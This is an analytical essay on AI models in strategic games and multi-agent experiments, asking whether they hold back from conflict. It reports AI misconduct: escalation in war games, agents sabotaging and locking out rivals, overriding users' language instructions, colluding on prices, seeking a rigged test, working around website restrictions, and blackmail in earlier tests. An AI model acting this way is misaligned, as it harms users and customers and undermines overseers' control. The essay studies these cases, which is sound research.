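The games are a poor test of whether AI systems will hold back, because the rules made holding back nearly worthless. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. In one scenario, the side with more territory after 15 turns took everything. In other briefings, the leader was told he would lose his allies if he backed down. The alternative to competing in these games was defeat, and if defeat is as bad as nuclear war, any chance of winning justifies a strike.

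No model offered even a symbolic concession, which is still odd. Payne suggests that training may teach models how to escalate but not how to give in, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. The sample is also small, with two sides in each of 21 games. If each of those 42 players had a 7 per cent chance of yielding at some point in its game, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that none would.

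Earlier war games had similar results. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. In another 2024 study that Payne cites, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same scenario of a crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected what the models did.

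### Diplomacy and repeated dilemmas

The board game Diplomacy, set in Europe before the First World War, comes closer to a balance of power. Several players negotiate, and only self-interest makes them keep their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France in 20 matches. Larger models scored higher on average, although the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. Players win by taking territory, so these scores measure skill at competing and are little evidence of whether a model would rather not compete.

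Negotiation did not always help. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before it answers, ended with much less territory when players could talk than when they couldn't. In an analysis of 1,864 messages, models mostly proposed deals that were good for both sides, and their messages nearly always matched their stated aims, but they were less flexible than skilled human negotiators. Even when there is a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting, a player may be unable to find it or use it.

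The repeated prisoner's dilemma gives players a clearer choice between restraint and exploitation. In 2025, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of the game in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. According to Payne, Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models kept cooperating, which was disastrous for them among hostile players, while Claude adapted to its opponents.

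Copies of one model can also abandon restraint together. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and then defected at once, which reduced everyone's rewards. This is a small-scale example of the danger that similar systems will fail together.

The story around a game, as well as its payoffs, may affect how an AI plays. In an example from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o ran a company that could respect its users' privacy or violate it. Violating it earned 66 instead of 44 if the rival respected privacy, and 30 instead of 22 if the rival did not. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the model defected by violating privacy. In another example, an agent reported truthfully under a contract even though doing so risked bankruptcy.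 The examples come from different games, so they don't show how much of the contrast was due to the story.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, taking a share of the pot without contributing to it. Theory predicts this for selfish players who cannot leave the game, so better reasoning may bring a model closer to the theory and make it less cooperative. Free-riding is defection, even if it looks peaceful, and it differs from the choice of loners in the optional version of the game, who neither contribute nor take a share.

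### Three agents with conflicting orders

The best evidence that AI systems can hold back comes from an experiment that gave them a real chance to stop. Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. They had four hours, and the researchers ran 120 episodes for each model they tested.

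The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. An episode could then end with one agent locking the others out by force, all but one giving up, or all three agreeing to a truce, but some conflicts never ended.

Most episodes with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent ended in a truce. In many of the successful episodes, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to step in. A truce was a bargain, so the closest the agents came to abstaining was giving up, when an agent accepted that it would not finish its task.

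In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents agreed to build competing versions and keep whichever ran best, and the losers gave way as agreed. Fearon had argued that rivals could settle a dispute over an indivisible prize by lottery if the loser would accept the result, as the losers did here. The agents could still act selfishly. In one episode, the agent using the programming language Rust looked for a test that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour its own version.

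This result is encouraging, but it has several limits. The agents were copies of one model, so each may have found the others unusually easy to understand. They were fighting over an office task, none could have gained lasting power by winning, and a person was available to settle the dispute. Anthropic also reports that the more capable Mythos models often locked their rivals out before making peace, and making peace later would help little if the first lock-out were permanent.

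The agents' agreement also overrode their users' instructions, since two of the three abandoned the language they had been told to use. This harmed nobody, but another of Anthropic's experiments showed more plainly that AI systems could settle their differences peacefully at other people's expense. Three to eight agents with identical costs sold goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

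The agents were few and similar, and they made repeated decisions that the others could see, which are the conditions Drexler expects to favour collusion. Their behaviour also gives some support to Yudkowsky's prediction that AI systems will cooperate with one another and leave people out. But the agents had no reason to protect their customers, and they were very different from the varied critics with opposed goals that Drexler proposes.

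### One bad member in a group

Saklakov conjectures that a single AI with a reason to seize control can end the peace among many AIs. An experiment could test part of this by placing one agent that always defects among agents that would otherwise hold back, and watching what the others do.

The design used in *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) could be adapted to test how far a lone defector's example spreads. The paper reports 108 public goods games using GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Each game had ten agents and lasted ten rounds. Zero, one or two of the agents served as "anchors", and the researchers also varied whether agents could see who had contributed and whether they knew when the game would end. An adapted version could include one anchor that never contributes and measure how much the other nine agents contribute.

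A single defector would do little direct damage. Each of the ten agents starts with 10 tokens, and the game triples the group's contributions and divides the total equally. If all ten contribute everything, each ends the first round with 30. If one keeps its tokens, it ends with 37 and the others with 27. The nine lose a tenth of what they would have had, whereas a superintelligence that seized control could take everything at once. Most of the danger in the game is that the other agents will copy the defector.

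A collective-risk dilemma is closer to that situation. Its players risk losing what they have kept if the group's contributions fall short of a target. If the target requires everyone to contribute, a single defector makes the group miss it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) finds that language models in a game of this kind cooperate without adapting. Such agents would be unlikely to start a cascade of retaliation, but they might also be slow to resist a real defector.

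In one Anthropic experiment, an agent had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which road to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent.

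Newer models were therefore better at coping with one dishonest source. The experiment tests only detection, which is the first step in stopping a defector. The source followed a script, so it could not change its story once the agent began to discount its claims. The agent could also ignore the source without harm, whereas a rogue superintelligence would still be dangerous after everyone had stopped believing it.

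A group also needs to listen when one member notices something the others have missed. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents choosing between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. In 400 episodes per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups of the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. A single agent that had all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Drexler hopes that a lone critic could expose a plot among AI systems, but most of these groups might have ignored one.

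AI agents that work together may also fail to report one another. In 2026, a swarm of AI agents that shared a message board carried out a cyberattack. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that there is so far no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. Drexler argues that one of many agents would probably report a plot, but his argument requires the agents to be independent. Agents built on the same model and given the same task are not independent, so it is less surprising if none of them reports the others.

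### Did the agents go rogue?

Some agents have also pressed on outside these games. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on real websites that nobody had intended, and in some of them it worked around a restriction when it could have stopped. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. It turned off live internet access for its internal tests, according to Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026).

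An agent can hold back by stopping at a restriction before its task is finished, but these agents did not stop. However, the report is a collection of cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often Claude reached a restriction and stopped.

Deven Desai, a professor of law and ethics, objects to calling such agents rogue because the word suggests that the companies could not have controlled them. In Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), Desai argues that the agents pursue goals that people gave them, and that software will try every route to its goal if nobody specifies what it may not do. The title refers to a 1983 film in which a computer plays a war game that could start a real nuclear war.

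Anthropic's own assessment of earlier security incidents partly supports this view. Anthropic found recurring recklessness, meaning that Claude was willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. This is a fault in how an agent carries out its orders. An agent that oversteps while doing its assigned work is not pursuing its own ends, so it is not rogue.

Desai's claim that only humans go rogue is too broad. On its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic describes experiments in which a model acted against a user's instructions for a motive of its own, such as protecting another model or influencing an evaluation. These staged cases show that a model's aims can differ from its instructions, but not that such a model could escape control.

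Whether an agent chose its goal or was given it matters a great deal for deciding who is responsible, but less for predicting a conflict. In the theory, an agent fights if it does better by fighting than by holding back, wherever its goal came from. The three programming agents fought over goals that people had assigned to them. An agent told to finish a job no matter what has an outside option worth almost nothing, and would have the same reason to resist interruption as one that had chosen the job itself.

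### From today's models to a rational superintelligence

A model's behavior in a game may come largely from the role it was told to play. Payne's models received detailed character sketches of two leaders. One was cautious and anxious about looking weak, and the other was unpredictable, ambitious and willing to take risks. Payne notes that each model played both leaders and that the three models behaved very differently under the same instructions. That is good evidence that the differences came from the models, but the shared instructions could still explain what all three had in common, including their refusal to yield.

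Other experiments give their players hints. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), each player chooses green or brown. A player earns 7 from each green neighbour by choosing green, or 10 by choosing brown, and earns nothing from brown neighbours either way. The prompt said that both players would earn more if they both chose green, and that the model's neighbours were people. As the title suggests, a group of models can cooperate much as a human group does even if its members do not behave like individual humans, so researchers should be careful about using models as stand-ins for people. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also gives its players the rules, worked payoffs and a full history of play. An AI system in a real conflict would have to work out the rules and payoffs for itself.

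Models also learn from a great deal of human writing about strategy, including Cold War books on how to threaten and escalate. Payne considers this a possible reason why they treated small nuclear weapons as usable. The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recognise the game and repeat a familiar answer. Stories may also influence models. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic traced blackmail by Claude in earlier tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on survival, and says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. Behaviour learned from stories is still real behaviour, but it is weak evidence about what a rational agent would work out for itself.

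Another difficulty is that the stakes in these games are low. A model loses nothing by starting a simulated nuclear war, and it might be more careful in a real one. But models can't always tell a simulation from reality. In the security incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. An agent that treats real events as a test may behave as it does in tests.

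The largest gap is between these models and the theory's ideal agent, which has fixed preferences, makes no mistakes and isn't affected by how a problem is worded. Today's models submit invalid orders, and their choices can depend on the story used to present the game. GPT-5.2 often recognised that opponents were exploiting its restraint but did not change course until it had a deadline. Researchers also don't know what a model values. They can give it points for winning, but it may not value those points. A model's refusal to surrender therefore can't refute the claim that a rational agent would hold back when it gained by doing so.

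Comparing a model's choices with an exact prediction would be more informative. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), models and people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 65 if both cooperate and 35 if both defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 100. If selfish players know which round is the last, they should defect throughout. If the game ends at random and a player's partner will defect for good after one betrayal, cooperating is worthwhile when the chance of another round is at least about 54 per cent, so an agent that followed the theory would change its play near that figure.

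The same method could test abstaining. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (2025) describes a game in which defecting yields 2 against a cooperator and 0 against a defector, while leaving yields a fixed amount between 0 and 1. If a model is told that its partner will take part and has a 25 per cent chance of cooperating, defecting yields 0.5 on average, so a selfish model should leave whenever leaving yields more. A model that kept competing when leaving yielded 0.9 would be ignoring the value of staying out. A model that left for 0.6 but stayed for 0.4 would be abstaining for the reason given in the theory.
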